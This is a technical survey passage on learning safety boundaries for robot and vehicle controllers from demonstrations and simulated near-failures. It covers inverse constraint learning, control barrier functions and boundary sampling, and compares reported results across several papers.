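Some logs contain no failures because skilled operators recorded them. These demonstrations can still show where the unsafe states are if the operator's goal is known. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), Chou, Berenson and Ozay assume that the demonstrator took the safe route that best met this goal. Any better route that obeys the known rules of motion must then be unsafe, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

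They illustrate this with a 5-by-5 grid in which some cells form a U-shaped obstacle. The demonstrator takes the shortest safe path between two cells. Before the first demonstration, any combination of cells could be unsafe, which gives 2²⁵ possibilities, or about 34 million. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using safe paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
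| Adding inferred unsafe paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the safe paths leave eight cells unvisited. Each could be safe or unsafe, which gives 256 possibilities. Adding the unsafe paths cuts these to three. More demonstrations couldn't distinguish between the remaining three, because no shorter path passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

Unsafe paths are most informative when they differ only slightly from a safe one. An unsafe path through ten unknown cells shows only that at least one of them is unsafe, but if the path differs from a safe demonstration in a single cell, that cell must be the unsafe one. Such pairs show where the safety boundary lies, as boundary pairs do in refusal training.

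Chou and colleagues also prove that, in a system that moves at most a distance Δx per step, this method can show that a state is unsafe only if the state lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. That is enough to place the boundary, but the method often can't recover all of it. Along a long, straight wall, for example, the demonstrator's path may already be straight, so there is no shorter path to learn from.

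The inference also depends on the demonstrator being nearly optimal. When people steered a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its objective value (lower is better) was less than 90% of the demonstrated route's. Between 90% and 100%, they assigned a probability of being unsafe that decreased as the value rose. They reconstructed the obstacle less accurately than in any of their other experiments.

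### Labels for a barrier function

A control barrier function turns a safety boundary into a filter on a controller's actions. It gives each state a score B(s), which is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. From every state in the set, there must be an action for which

rate of change of B ≥ −β · B(s)

for some positive constant β. The score can fall quickly deep inside the set, but it can't fall at all at the edge. The filter changes the controller's planned action as little as possible while meeting this condition.

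To learn B from data, a developer normally needs both safe and unsafe states. ROCBF learns from safe demonstrations and treats the outermost demonstrated states as the unsafe ones. To identify them, it counts how many other states have a given state among their closest neighbours, a technique called reverse nearest neighbours. This count is usually high for states in the middle of the data and low for those at the edge.

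But a low count doesn't prove that a state is near danger. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, tested ROCBF on balancing an inverted pendulum. ROCBF labelled some states near the upright goal position unsafe, although they were well inside the safe set.

Yang and Sibai instead compare the expert with a reference controller that pursues the same goal but ignores safety. Their method, inverse constraint learning, trains a network to give low scores to states the expert visits and high scores to states a simulated controller visits. The simulated controller follows the reference but avoids states the network currently scores as unsafe. After several rounds, the network labels a new set of simulated states, and the barrier function is trained on those labels.

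The table gives collision and success rates for barrier functions trained with each kind of label. The simple robot can move in any direction, while the car has a fixed speed and can only steer.

| Task | ROCBF: collisions, successes | Inverse constraint learning | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 0%, 9.8% | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% |
| Pendulum | 5.0%, 95.0% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
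| Car | 69.3%, 6.4% | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Quadrotor drone | 75.0%, 0% | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% |

Poor labels made some controllers too cautious and others unsafe. With ROCBF, the simple robot never collided but rarely reached its goal, while the car and drone usually crashed. With inverse constraint learning, the pendulum and car did nearly as well as with true labels, but the drone crashed about eleven times as often.

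The comparison somewhat favours inverse constraint learning, because Yang and Sibai generated the demonstrations by adding a safety filter to the same reference controller that they gave to their method. With a human expert, the method could learn the expert's habits as constraints. If the expert prefers to avoid a safe road that the reference controller uses, the network will learn that the road is unsafe. The results were also sensitive to the score above which a state counted as unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task.

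A developer with labelled safe and unsafe states can train the barrier function directly, but the function may give high scores to states unlike any in the log. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) add a training term that lowers the scores of states reached by randomly chosen actions. The resulting filter steers the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones, and it maintained safety better than the other methods they tested. In their simplest navigation task, they left out all states within three units of the obstacle's edge. That band has no labels, so the training procedure determines where the boundary falls within it.

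### Making near-failures in a simulator

A developer can use a simulator to produce states near the edge without risking a real crash. Yu, Hirayama and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Neural Barriers for Scalable Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance*, did this in two steps for a robot moving among pedestrians. In the first step, they ran a crude controller that often caused collisions, labelled the resulting states by whether a collision occurred, and trained a barrier function on them.

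The next step, boundary refinement, takes states that the function scores as only just safe. If the robot is already in a collision, the state is labeled unsafe. Otherwise, the method samples several actions and simulates the one with the best predicted score. If even that action leads to a collision, both the state and its successor are labeled unsafe. The function is then retrained on these examples, and the process repeats until it converges.

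Refinement resembles uncertainty sampling, with the simulator supplying the labels. It rechecks only states that the function classifies as safe, so it can find places where the boundary is too permissive, but it won't directly correct safe states misclassified as unsafe.

Yu and colleagues' learning curves show that collisions keep falling after refinement begins. But they didn't compare refinement with training on the same number of randomly chosen states, so how much data refinement saves is unknown.

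Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) did measure a saving in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*. They calculate trajectories that barely avoid a violation, using the fact that such a trajectory normally touches the edge of the permitted region while moving parallel to it. For instance, a car that only just stays on a track has no sideways speed towards the edge when it gets there.

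The method has three steps:

1. Choose random states inside the permitted region.
2. Adjust each one until it lies on the region's edge and the system is moving parallel to that edge.
3. Run the equations of motion backwards from there to find the earlier states that lead to this near-miss.

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory, supplies the control inputs for the backward run. The states along this run lie on the edge of the feasible set, which may be far from the edge of the track, because a car in the middle of the road can already be going too fast for the next bend.

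Dallas and colleagues tested this on a model of a racing car with eight state variables. In each training set, 40% of the samples came from inside the safe region. The other 60% came from the calculated near-misses or from uniform sampling around the boundary. They scored how well each learned safe set overlapped with a reference set, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Network and training samples | Calculated near-misses | Uniform boundary sampling |
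|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 45,000 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Two layers, 60,000 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Three layers, 45,000 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Three layers, 60,000 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

For both networks, 45,000 samples with calculated near-misses gave a better match to the reference set than 60,000 uniform samples, so near-misses made it possible to use at least a quarter fewer samples. The reduction could be much larger, but this experiment can't measure it because adding uniform samples didn't improve the match. The reference set was the output of a larger network with more training, since computing the exact set was impractical.

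The choice of samples mattered most when training was short. After 30,000 passes through the data, including near-misses cut the two-layer network's failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30, but the three-layer network's rate fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. After 70,000 passes, the three-layer network's overlap was 0.75 with near-misses and 0.72 without. In the example Dallas and colleagues plotted, uniform sampling made the learned safe set too large, so a filter based on it would have intervened too late.

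They also tried the filter on a real car with a human driver. It slowed the car from 13.5 metres per second on the straights to 9.7 at the bends and kept it on the track. But the calculation requires the equations of motion. A developer with only a fixed log would first have to estimate them from that log, which may contain little data from the near-failures where accuracy matters most.
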